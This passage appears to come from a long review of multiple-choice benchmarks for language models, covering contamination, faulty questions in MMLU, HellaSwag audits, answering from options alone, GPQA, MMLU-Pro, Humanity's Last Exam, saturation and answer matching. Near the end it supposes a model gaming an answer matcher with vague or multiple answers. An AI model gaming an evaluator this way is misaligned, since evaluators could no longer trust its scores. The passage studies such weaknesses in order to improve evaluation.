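| Web search, with GPT-5 reading the results | 45% |
| Hidden option or word, average of six models | 72.5% |

The text search flagged 66.7% of the philosophy questions. That was probably only six questions out of nine, since 513 questions across 57 subjects is nine per subject. By the paper's estimate, leaks raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject area.

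The 72.5% is harder to interpret because it includes partial matches. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, reproduced part of the hidden text in 76.6% of cases but never all of it. A model can fill some gaps without having been trained on the question. In MMLU's moral scenarios, the options are "Wrong, Wrong", "Wrong, Not wrong", "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong", so anyone could work out a missing one from the other three. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three models correctly guessed a few hidden options even in newly written questions, though far fewer than in older question sets. The test can also miss a leak if a model has memorized the correct answer but not the wrong options.

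Rewording questions gives some idea of how much models gain from remembering them. When 100 MMLU questions were rewritten to refer to things indirectly, the six models in the 513-question comparison lost an average of 7.0 points, and 19.8 points in law and in ethics. But indirect questions are also harder to understand, so memory may not explain the whole drop. *MMLU-CF* (2024) introduced a replacement for MMLU with new, reworded questions and reported a score well below the 88.0% on the original. Its questions were also selected by difficulty, so that drop doesn't measure contamination alone either.

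*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) reported that many methods for detecting contamination had been tried only on older tests, while developers were moving to harder tests of mathematics and programming.

### Wrong and ambiguous questions in MMLU

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts judged whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option was the one MMLU marked as correct. They also looked up the original source where possible. The researchers published the questions, with their faults labelled, as MMLU-Redux.

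More than 9% of these questions were faulty. Adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have errors. Virology was the worst subject: 57% of its questions were faulty, and about a third had a wrong answer marked as correct. One faulty question includes the suggestion to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

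Some of the faults came from careless copying. More than 20% of the college chemistry questions were faulty. In some, part of a long question had become option A, and option D was missing. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. A formal logic question treats (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the brackets make no difference. Other questions depend on American law without specifying it.

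A model with perfect knowledge would score about 93.5% if it lost a mark on every faulty question. The real limit is somewhat higher, because the answer key can still be right when a question is unclear. But the best models were already scoring close to 90%, so faulty questions could account for more than half of their errors.

In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the gold answers, since knowledge of the subject would not lead them to a wrong one. The scores are weak evidence of memorisation, because the faulty group includes unclear questions with correct gold answers.

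Gema and colleagues also report large changes in ranking when they counted only the sound questions. On virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model went from 16th of more than 50 models to first of only ten. Among those ten, it rose from eighth place to joint first. Only 43 virology questions were sound, and the ten models' scores on them ranged from 86% to 93%, a difference of three questions.

Faulty questions can't explain one of the other changes, the fall in GPT-4's score on human sexuality from 91% to 43% when only sound questions counted. Even if GPT-4 had got every faulty question right, at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty to produce that drop, and the worst subject had 57%. The two scores probably come from different runs or sets of questions, so the error rates are more trustworthy than the changes in rank.

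### An audit of HellaSwag

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), Pavel Chizhov and colleagues reported typing errors, bad grammar and nonsensical options in HellaSwag. They used Anthropic's Claude to check the questions, and it flagged some as having more than one correct option. Option length was also a problem, since a small Llama model scored 72% when the correct answer was the longest option and 59% when a wrong one was.

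The researchers then removed the opening text and had models choose the most probable ending. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, including many wrong ones. Replacing the opening with the dummy text "Lorem ipsum" gave similar results. For about 18% of the questions, all ten models in one comparison picked the right ending without being given the opening.

The 68% makes the problem look worse than it is, because a model that is usually right both with and without the opening will often give the same answer twice. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 84% with the opening and 62% without it. The opening added 22 points, although 62% is far above the 25% expected by chance.

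Chizhov and colleagues removed questions with faulty grammar, doubtful gold answers or options of very different lengths. They also removed those that at least seven of the ten models had answered without the opening. This left 1,525 of the 10,042 questions (15.2%). On this smaller set, called GoldenSwag, larger models scored higher than before and smaller ones lower. Without the opening, the smaller models fell below chance, partly because the filtering had removed questions that these same models could guess.

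### Answering without the question

BERT needed thousands of training questions to learn the cues in SWAG's endings. Later models could often answer from the options alone after seeing a few solved examples. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the options from ARC's Challenge set, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter. The largest Llama 2 model scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline.

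The researchers tested whether the models were remembering the answers by showing them the question with useless options, for instance blank ones or the correct answer beside all four letters. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and none did much better than the baseline. But the test would miss a model that had seen the options in another order.

Next, the researchers showed the models each option separately and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, still without the question. The models were therefore comparing the options as well as reacting to the wording of each one.

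Such a comparison may be shallow or quite clever. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might guess that the question is about recycling and choose the can because it is recyclable, which takes some knowledge of materials.

Balepur and colleagues tested this second possibility by having models write a question to fit the options and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 had written an answerable question and picked the gold answer. In 42% of them, Llama 2's question meant the same as the original, though none was identical. Inferring the original question explains only part of the success. When Llama 2's question was answerable but different from the original, a person answering it would have reached the gold answer only 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

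In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), when GPT-5 Mini saw only the answer choices and not the question, its accuracy rose slightly as it reasoned for longer. Its written reasoning is some evidence of how it chose, but not proof.

Nikhil Chandak and colleagues treat a model's success without seeing the question as evidence that the test is flawed. Balepur and colleagues object that a model that works out the missing question and answers it has done much of what the test requires. This is a fair defence of the model, which would presumably have answered the full question too. The test may still be flawed, because options that reveal the question may also make the answer easier to find. A model could also reproduce a question it remembers from training, so a match with the original doesn't prove that the model inferred it.

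A model that guesses answers from the options on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, can look more dangerous than it is. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to keep such knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. To measure the result, the researchers removed the biology questions that models could answer by shortcuts, leaving 868 in a set called WMDP-Bio Robust. Models did much better on the removed questions than on those that remained. A score on the full biology test can therefore make filtering look less effective than it was, though the removed questions may also have been easier in other ways.

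### Twelve benchmarks under the same checks

Balepur and colleagues found that 23% of 39 earlier papers on multiple-choice sets reported no quality control. In a 2026 audit, they then checked 12 benchmarks for leaks, shortcuts and bad writing. They sampled up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark, with fewer from three small sets: TruthfulQA (409), the algebra set AQuA (127) and the SAT (104).

To find shortcuts, researchers had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. They suspected a shortcut if the models' majority answer was right but the guessed question didn't match the original.

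To judge the writing, they used 19 rules from a study of nursing exams. For example, a question should have one best answer, plausible distractors and options of similar length. It should not include "none of the above", and numerical options should be in ascending order. In that study, a question was unacceptable if it broke two or more rules.

| Benchmark | Source of questions | Found online | Right from options alone | Suspected shortcut | Broke two or more writing rules |
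|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | exams | 17% | 22% | 20% | 44% |
| ARC | exams | 38% | 55% | 6% | 43% |
| MMLU | exams | 45% | 49% | 9% | 64% |
| SAT mathematics | exams | 24% | 38% | 21% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | online workers | 6% | 14% | 4% | 96% |
| OpenBookQA | online workers | 4% | 51% | 21% | 90% |
| PIQA | online workers | 5% | 88% | 20% | 92% |
| QASC (school science) | online workers | 6% | 13% | 4% | 97% |
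| SocialIQA (social situations) | online workers | 0% | 52% | 23% | 95% |
| HellaSwag | language model | 0% | 84% | 14% | 100% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | experts and models | 6% | 27% | 10% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | researchers | 47% | 83% | 6% | 97% |

Exam questions had fewer writing faults but were more often online, many of them on flashcard and tutoring sites. HellaSwag's questions broke about eight of the 19 rules on average, but some of the rules don't suit it. For example, one forbids incomplete sentences, and HellaSwag consists of texts to complete.

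On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the questions from the options alone. Suspected shortcuts fell to 6% after the researchers set aside cases where the models had worked out what the question was. The options are often full statements about a popular belief, so the subject of the question is easy to guess. The models may also have remembered some questions, since 47% were online.

The shortcut figures also include lucky guesses. AQuA has five options per question, so the models' 22% accuracy is close to the 20% expected from blind guessing. Yet nearly all of those correct answers count as suspected shortcuts, because the models had not worked out the question.

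### How reliable the judges were

Language models made most of these judgements, so the researchers compared them with 8,042 human labels. They wrote 3,919 of the labels and took the other 4,123 from an earlier study of student exams. For each kind of fault, a second person relabelled a sample and agreed with the first at least 84% of the time.

The table shows the model with the best overall agreement on each task. The "constant answer" column gives the accuracy of always reporting a fault or never reporting one, whichever is more accurate. The last column is out of 100.

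| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Constant answer | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question is online | Google and GPT-5 | 71% | 54% | 44 |
| Guessed question differs from original | GPT-5 | 82% | 64% | 61 |
| Writing fault, benchmark questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 74% | 53 |
| Writing fault, student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 93% | 33 |

These checks are moderately reliable at best. When the web search reported a leak, it was right 86% of the time, but it missed more than 40% of the questions that people had found online. On student exams, Gemini would have been more accurate if it had never reported a fault, although it would then have found none.

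If judges wrongly reported a fault 5% of the time on each of the 19 rules, independently, about a quarter of perfectly written questions would appear to break two or more, the same as the figure for the SAT. Errors at that rate can't account for the figures above 90%, but the figures in the middle of the table are less certain. The audit used the best judge for each rule, which should have reduced such errors.

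### Effects on rankings, and repairs

The ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two writing rules and 83% on the others. Removing the badly written questions moved some models by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the leaked questions or those with suspected shortcuts didn't change the ranking.

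Part of the two-place change came from using fewer questions, since Gemini was already second and Claude third in random selections of the same size. The top three had started within 1.3 points of one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also checked the questions against seven of the 19 writing rules, and it may have been more likely to approve questions it found easy to understand.

Balepur and colleagues also checked whether repaired benchmarks were better than the originals. In GoldenSwag, 4% of questions had more than one correct option, compared with 18% in HellaSwag, but 79% had inconsistent grammar, compared with 68%. In MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, the share of questions with a distractor that was also correct rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible distractors from 7% to 17%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles.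 The gold answer is "zero", but a distractor written by a language model is "does not change", which means the same thing.

The 10% for the original MMLU is probably too high, since Gema and colleagues' experts estimated 6.49% for all errors combined. MMLU-Pro was also likely to have somewhat more errors because it has up to nine distractors per question instead of three, and each is another chance for a mistake. Even so, an extra correct option lowers scores without making the question a better test of knowledge.

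Language models were not much help in fixing faulty questions. The researchers asked GPT-5.2, a Claude Sonnet model and a large Qwen model to rewrite TruthfulQA questions, and told them which faults had been detected in each. The share of questions that broke two or more writing rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new fault.

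## Expert questions, more options and saturation, 2023 to 2026

Correcting MMLU's faulty questions would not have made the others harder. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and more than a year later GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other leading models still scored 86% or 87%, according to *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024). Researchers tried to make multiple choice difficult again, mainly by having specialists write the questions and by adding more wrong answers to choose from.

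### Questions for specialists

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in November 2023. Levesque and colleagues had also wanted their pronoun questions to be Google-proof, but Rein and colleagues tested their questions on people. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Specialists wrote the questions, and others who had or were working towards a PhD in the same field tried to answer them. Skilled people from outside the field also tried, with unrestricted web access, and spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question.

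The specialists scored 65% and the outsiders 34%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 53% and 12%, so half an hour of searching helped the outsiders very little. The specialists' score rises to 74% after allowing for problems they recognised in retrospect. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) treats this 74% as an estimate of how objective the questions are. By that estimate, the gold answer would be open to dispute on about a quarter of them.

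Most developers report scores on a smaller set, GPQA Diamond, which keeps the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Requiring both specialists to be correct removes many bad gold answers. If a question has no defensible answer and two specialists pick at random, both will match the gold answer only one time in 16. The requirement doesn't remove questions where both specialists made the same mistake as the question's author. The specialists' own results also can't provide a fair human score on Diamond, because the selection guarantees them 100%.

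GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out, or 19% after correction for guessing. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists the top five scores from a set of models released in 2025: 87.7% for Grok 4, 85.4% for GPT-5, 84.4% for Gemini 2.5, 83.4% for Claude 4.5 and 82.9% for GLM 4.6. Stronger models have come out since.

### What a one-point lead is worth

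One percentage point on GPQA Diamond is two questions. For a model that scores 88%, the standard error is

√(0.88 × 0.12/198) ≈ 2.3 points,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 93%. If two models score about 88% and their marks are unrelated, a lead of less than 6.4 points could easily be luck. Both models answer the same questions, though, and with a correlation of 0.5 between their marks the threshold falls to about 4.5 points. A one-point lead is well short of either figure. To make it significant at that correlation would take about 4,000 questions.

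Grok 4 and GLM 4.6 are 4.8 points apart, just under the 4.9-point threshold for their scores if the correlation is the same. So the list doesn't reliably separate even the first model from the fifth.

### Ten options instead of four

MMLU-Pro, from June 2024, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Wang and colleagues made it as follows:

1. They ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of them got right. This left 8,051.
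2. They added problems from a science and engineering website and from two university-level sets, TheoremQA and SciBench. Where a problem had no options, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three distractors.
3. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote six more distractors for each question.
4. Experts checked the gold answers. They removed questions that lacked information, needed a picture or didn't suit multiple choice.
5. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked for distractors that might also be right, and experts decided which to delete.

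The review found 2,266 distractors that were also correct, 1,953 of them in questions from MMLU, though a later audit suggests that it missed many others. The deletions left 17% of the questions with fewer than ten options. The average is 9.47 options, so random guessing would get about 11% of the questions right.

GPT-4o led MMLU-Pro at launch with 72.6%, compared with 88.7% on MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo was two points behind it on MMLU and nine points behind on MMLU-Pro, so the new test separated them better. Fewer lucky guesses explain almost none of GPT-4o's lower score, which still falls from 85% to 69% after correction for guessing.

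The rest could come from harder questions or from the extra distractors. Wang and colleagues changed both at once, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. Writing out its reasoning before answering raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro but only 1.5 on MMLU, which is some evidence that the questions themselves were harder. MMLU-Pro was also less sensitive to prompt wording. Across 24 prompts, a model's score typically varied by about 2 points, compared with 4 or 5 on MMLU.

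Filtering with weak models had an advantage over the method behind HellaSwag because it removed easy questions without singling out the ones that the best models of the day happened to get wrong. But it probably lowered the scores of the eight small models used as the filter, and of others like them.

*SuperGPQA* (2025) extended expert questions to 285 graduate disciplines. Its contributors came from universities and companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, and included Yubo Wang, who was first author on MMLU-Pro. In their 2026 audit, Balepur and colleagues found its questions online much less often than MMLU's and found them harder to answer from the options alone. Researchers have also kept adding distractors to older questions. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026), for instance, describes a version of MMLU-Pro with more than ten options.

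### One hundred options

In April 2026, Lee and Son went much further in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*. They gave models a list of Korean sentences and asked for the only one with a spelling or spacing mistake. In one example, the mistake is a space between "train" and the particle for "than", because Korean writes the two together as one word.

They made 30 sentences with mistakes and used correct sentences as the distractors. Three spell checkers had to agree on every sentence. For each mistake and each list length from 4 to 100, they drew 1,000 sets of distractors and shuffled the order. The table shows results from the harder version of the test, in which the distractors included more complex sentences. The fourth column is the share of its chance-corrected score that a model lost when the list grew from 4 to 100 options. The last column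 is the share of its answers that fell among the first 20 of the 100 positions, which should be about 20%.

| Model | 4 options | 100 options | Corrected score lost | Answers in first 20 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8% | 85.7% | 13% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 26% | 16% |
| A.X 4.0 (SK Telecom) | 89.0% | 56.6% | 34% | 8% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think (Naver) | 92.6% | 21.2% | 77% | 71% |
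| EXAONE 4.0 (LG) | 81.2% | 14.0% | 82% | 64% |

HyperCLOVA X Think was ahead of A.X 4.0 and only six points behind the best model with four options, but it was 35 points behind A.X with 100. The longer lists also made it possible to see that when HyperCLOVA X Think and EXAONE were unsure, they mostly chose something near the top of the list, wherever the mistake was.

Lee and Son take the falls as a sign that shortcuts had inflated the four-option scores. The position habit is good evidence of a shortcut at 100 options, but the falls alone are not, because each added distractor gives a model another chance to choose wrongly. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of preferring any given distractor to the right answer, independently of the others. It will score 97% with three distractors and 37% with 99, although its ability is the same. The same calculation would lower HyperCLOVA X Think's 92.6%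 to about 8% with 100 options, and it did better than that. Correcting for chance doesn't remove this effect, since it allows only for blind guesses.

A list of 100 sentences is also long, and length alone can lower a model's accuracy. To test this, Lee and Son padded the prompts with irrelevant text in eight ways. At 100 options, the effect of the padding on accuracy varied by less than 14 points for the Gemini models and A.X, so length was probably not their main difficulty. For HyperCLOVA X Think it varied by 47 points on the easier lists, so length or unfamiliar text may have had a large effect. The experiment covers only one task, five models and 30 mistakes. It is unclear whether questions about law or chemistry would give the same results, and few exam questions have 99 plausible wrong answers.

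### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, uses multiple choice for only 24% of its 2,500 questions, each with at least five options. The rest ask for a short exact answer, which a language model checks against the correct one. Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed, partly for a share of $500,000 in prizes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). One multiple-choice question asks which of five classes of network makes a certain random process settle into a uniform distribution.

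Contributors had to try each question on several leading models first. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could qualify if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, contributors could change the number of options. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 qualifying questions, and expert reviewers then chose among them.

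At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. Picking at random among five options on the multiple-choice questions alone could earn up to 4.8% overall, so the first two models would have done about as well or better by guessing. The questions had been screened against all three models, so the test contains few that they could answer. The two highest scores came from models not used in the screening, o3-mini with 13.4% and DeepSeek-R1 with 8.5%, both on the text-only questions. The screening therefore partly explains the very low launch scores, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

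They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. *ReThinker* (2026) reports a score of about 25.4% for Grok 4, a model from July 2025. Akhtar and colleagues don't list the top scores they used, but their published error and the 11.4-point gap between first and fifth place are consistent with scores of about 38% and 26%.

### Disputed answers and the highest possible score

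Wrong gold answers limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly on these tests, as they do on MMLU. If five of GPQA Diamond's 198 gold answers were wrong, for example, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97.5%. A model could score higher only by luck, by having memorised the gold answers or by making the same mistakes as the question writers, so the difference between 97% and 99% would not measure knowledge of science.

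The problem is larger on Humanity's Last Exam. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. In an audit of 200 questions, experts still disagreed with 15.4% of the answers after the authors had a chance to reply. If the experts were right every time, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. Because the audit covered only 200 questions, that figure could be anywhere from about 80% to 90%.

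But an expert who disagrees isn't always right. On a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18% when several reviewers discussed each question and 25% when a single objection was enough. In some cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option listed, so a reviewer who looks for a perfect answer may wrongly reject them. Phan and colleagues removed user-reported errors and planned a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

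### How many tests had saturated

Akhtar and colleagues, who presented their study at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, measured how well 60 text-based benchmarks still separated the best models. They chose most of them from the reports of developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. For each test they took the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and calculated

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE,

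where SE is the standard error of the difference. R is small when the top five are close together compared with the uncertainty in their scores. The saturation index is then

index = exp(−R²).

It equals 1 when first and fifth place are tied and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. The researchers counted 0.7 or more as high saturation, which corresponds to an R of about 0.6 or less.

Their standard error is much larger than the usual one because they divide by the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so 2,500 questions count as 50. They argue that otherwise a few very large tests would have errors near zero and dominate the comparison. The last column below shows the index calculated with the usual standard error.

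| Test | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | SE in the study | R | Index | Index with ordinary SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 10.3 points | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

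By the study's index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. "Nearly half" is a rough figure, though, because the count depends heavily on the choice of error. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions to calculate the error, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band out of five. For GPQA Diamond, the five scores listed earlier give an index of 0.88 with the study's error and 0.16 with the ordinary one. There is some reason to use a larger error, since leaderboards mix scores that developers obtained with different prompts, and adding questions doesn't remove that noise.

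The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Akhtar and colleagues define a saturated test as one where the top models are both indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. But they use the best score so far as the ceiling, so any test whose top models have nearly the same score counts as saturated. LiveBench's top models scored about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this case as stagnation, which a better kind of model could end.

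### Format, age and size

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with closed formats, such as multiple choice, and 31 open-ended ones of similar age. They had expected closed formats to saturate faster, because models can guess or rule out options. Hiding the test questions also made no visible difference. Tests written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than those written by online workers.

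A benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation in an analysis of all the factors together. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Taken alone, that trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to fixed benchmarks, although the data don't establish the cause.

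Larger tests had lower indexes, partly because of the formula itself. If the five scores stay the same, adding questions reduces the error, which raises R and lowers the index. The advice to use more questions is still sound, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

The finding about hidden questions rests on only four private benchmarks. If two had saturated, the true rate for such tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The leaderboards were also a weakness because many were out of date, left out new models or tested them in different ways. The study's data also list GPQA Diamond with 564 questions instead of 198.

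The comparison of formats uses more data, but it could still miss a fairly large effect. If about half of each group had saturated, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of roughly 26 percentage points. The benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so a harder set of open questions could offset or exaggerate any effect of the format. Asking the same questions with and without options would test that effect more directly.

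## Free answers, and what multiple choice is still used for, 2024 to 2026

In 2025, two research groups gave models the same questions with and without answer options. Earlier that year, Balepur and colleagues had argued that the results would differ because picking an answer and producing one are separate skills.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

Balepur and colleagues cite studies in which a model's choices did not reliably agree with what it wrote, so a multiple-choice score may be a poor substitute for a test with free answers. They add that people mostly want chatbots to write things. In one collection of chats, only 6.3% of requests were factual questions of any kind.

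A fixed gold answer also works badly for some subjects. In one commonsense question, Ash "redeemed themselves" by retaking a failed test, and the options are that Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. The gold answer is "accomplished", but raters preferred another option. In the study that includes this example, people rated a distractor most plausible more than 20% of the time.

Balepur and colleagues also draw on research on exams. Students can pick the right option without fully understanding it, which becomes obvious when they have to write an answer. Multiple choice works well for testing whether students can recall and apply knowledge, but it is hard to write multiple-choice questions that test analysis or original work.

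They suggest two replacements. One removes the options, and the other keeps them but asks the model to justify its choice. For the question about heat, light and sound, a model might choose "fuel" and then explain that all three are forms of energy. A marker could give partial credit for that, and could take marks away from a model that picks "energy" for a bad reason. But someone then has to judge the explanation, which loses much of the easy marking of multiple choice, and models often write convincing explanations that don't reflect how they chose.

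Balepur and colleagues would keep multiple choice for reading comprehension, objective facts and tasks that consist of comparing answers, such as ranking search results. They would change the scoring to discourage guessing. A model could give a probability for each option, lose marks for wrong answers but not for blanks, or cross out only the options it is sure are wrong. They also recommend item response theory, a statistical method from exam research that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If weak models score better on a question than strong ones, its answer key is probably wrong.

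There is some evidence that answer format affects how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. The clearest divide, however, was between tests marked by a language model and all the others. Multiple-choice tests were not clearly separate from free-answer tests marked by exact matching, so how a test is marked may matter more than whether it shows options.

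### Training a model on the options alone

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, to pick the correct answer from the choices alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on. MMMU-Pro, in the last row, is a harder version of the picture test MMMU. The model saw neither its questions nor its pictures.

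| Test | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |

GoldenSwag did worse than HellaSwag, the set it was meant to repair. Filtering out the questions that untrained models could guess left plenty of cues for a model trained on the options. TruthfulQA had cut each question to two options because models could find the answer by looking for the odd one out, but that didn't work either.

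MMLU-Pro's answer options reveal more about which one is correct than MMLU's do, probably because GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the wrong answers but not the correct ones. SWAG had the same problem when a language model wrote its wrong endings.

These scores show how much a model can learn from the options, which may be more than it gains from them in an ordinary test. Given only the options, Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro with the extra training and 23% without it.

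### Matching a free answer to a reference

In their alternative, answer matching, the model under test is given only the question and writes an answer. A second model, the matcher, is then given the question, that answer and the gold answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. The matcher needs no physics to tell that "zero" and "does not change" are the same answer to a question about a change in atomic number, whereas a model that judges an answer without a reference has to work out the solution itself.

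To compare ways of marking, Chandak and colleagues measured how often each one agreed with the truth, after allowing for chance. The allowance is necessary because if a model is right 70% of the time, a marker who approves every answer will be right 70% of the time too. They used a measure called Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

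Perfect agreement gives 1. The chance figure is based on the average share of answers that the two markers approve, here (70% + 100%)/2 = 85%. Two markers who each approved 85% at random would agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. The marker who approves everything therefore gets (0.70 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about −0.18.

The researchers first used hard problems from MATH, where a program can check free answers by rule. They gave the problems to a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and compared each marking method with the program's results.

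| Way of marking | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model does the same | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze format | 0.07 |

In the fourth row, the tested model gets the mark only if it calls the gold answer true and every distractor false. It averaged about 50%, close to its 52% on free answers, but it often got different problems right on the two tests.

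Blind guessing explains only part of the low figure for ordinary multiple choice. Without options, the model failed 48% of the problems. Guessing among four options would get a quarter of those right, or 12% of the test. The published figures imply that multiple choice and the checking program disagreed on roughly a third of the problems, mostly because the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer. The options must have helped in other ways, for instance by letting the model rule some out or work backwards from them.

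No program can check most answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so two of the researchers marked about 800 free answers to each test by hand. The answers came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The markers could use the web and calculators, and they counted a number as correct if it was within 1% of the reference. When Qwen3-4B compared answers with the reference, it agreed with the human markers nearly as well as they agreed with each other, and larger models did as well as a person. Models that judged answers without a reference did worse, and in more than 80% of its errors, the best of them had accepted a wrong answer.

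### Effects on scores, rankings and cost

On the GPQA Diamond questions that made sense without options, models typically lost more than 20 points when they had to write the answer. The best model tested scored about 60%. Requiring free answers made an almost saturated set of questions useful again, though open formats also saturate eventually.

Rankings also changed. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose when they wrote their own answers, while Gemma 3 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell on MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies had tuned the rising models for conversation. The GPQA comparison used only 126 questions, so the standard error of a 60% score is over 4 points, and some of the smaller changes in rank may be due to chance.

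When a second model marks the answers, most of the cost still comes from the tested model's own writing. Across 17 models, answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 cost no more than multiple choice, and with Llama 4 Scout it cost less. Models wrote more when they saw options, often because they solved the problem first, found that their answer was not listed, and then started again or checked the options one by one. Multiple choice is still much cheaper for models that give only one letter without reasoning first.

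### Where answer matching can fail

The high agreement shows that a model can compare two answers. The human markers used the same reference answers as the model, so the agreement doesn't show that those references are right, and answer matching doesn't correct any wrong ones in GPQA. The markers also proposed the method, though they published their marks for others to check.

A model could exploit a matcher by giving a vague answer, or several answers in case one matches. Chandak and colleagues did not test for this, but they recommend also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only under the matcher arouses suspicion. They found no sign that matchers favoured their own answers, and rankings hardly changed when they replaced DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B. Both results matter for reproducibility, since anyone can download those models and keep using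 the same version.

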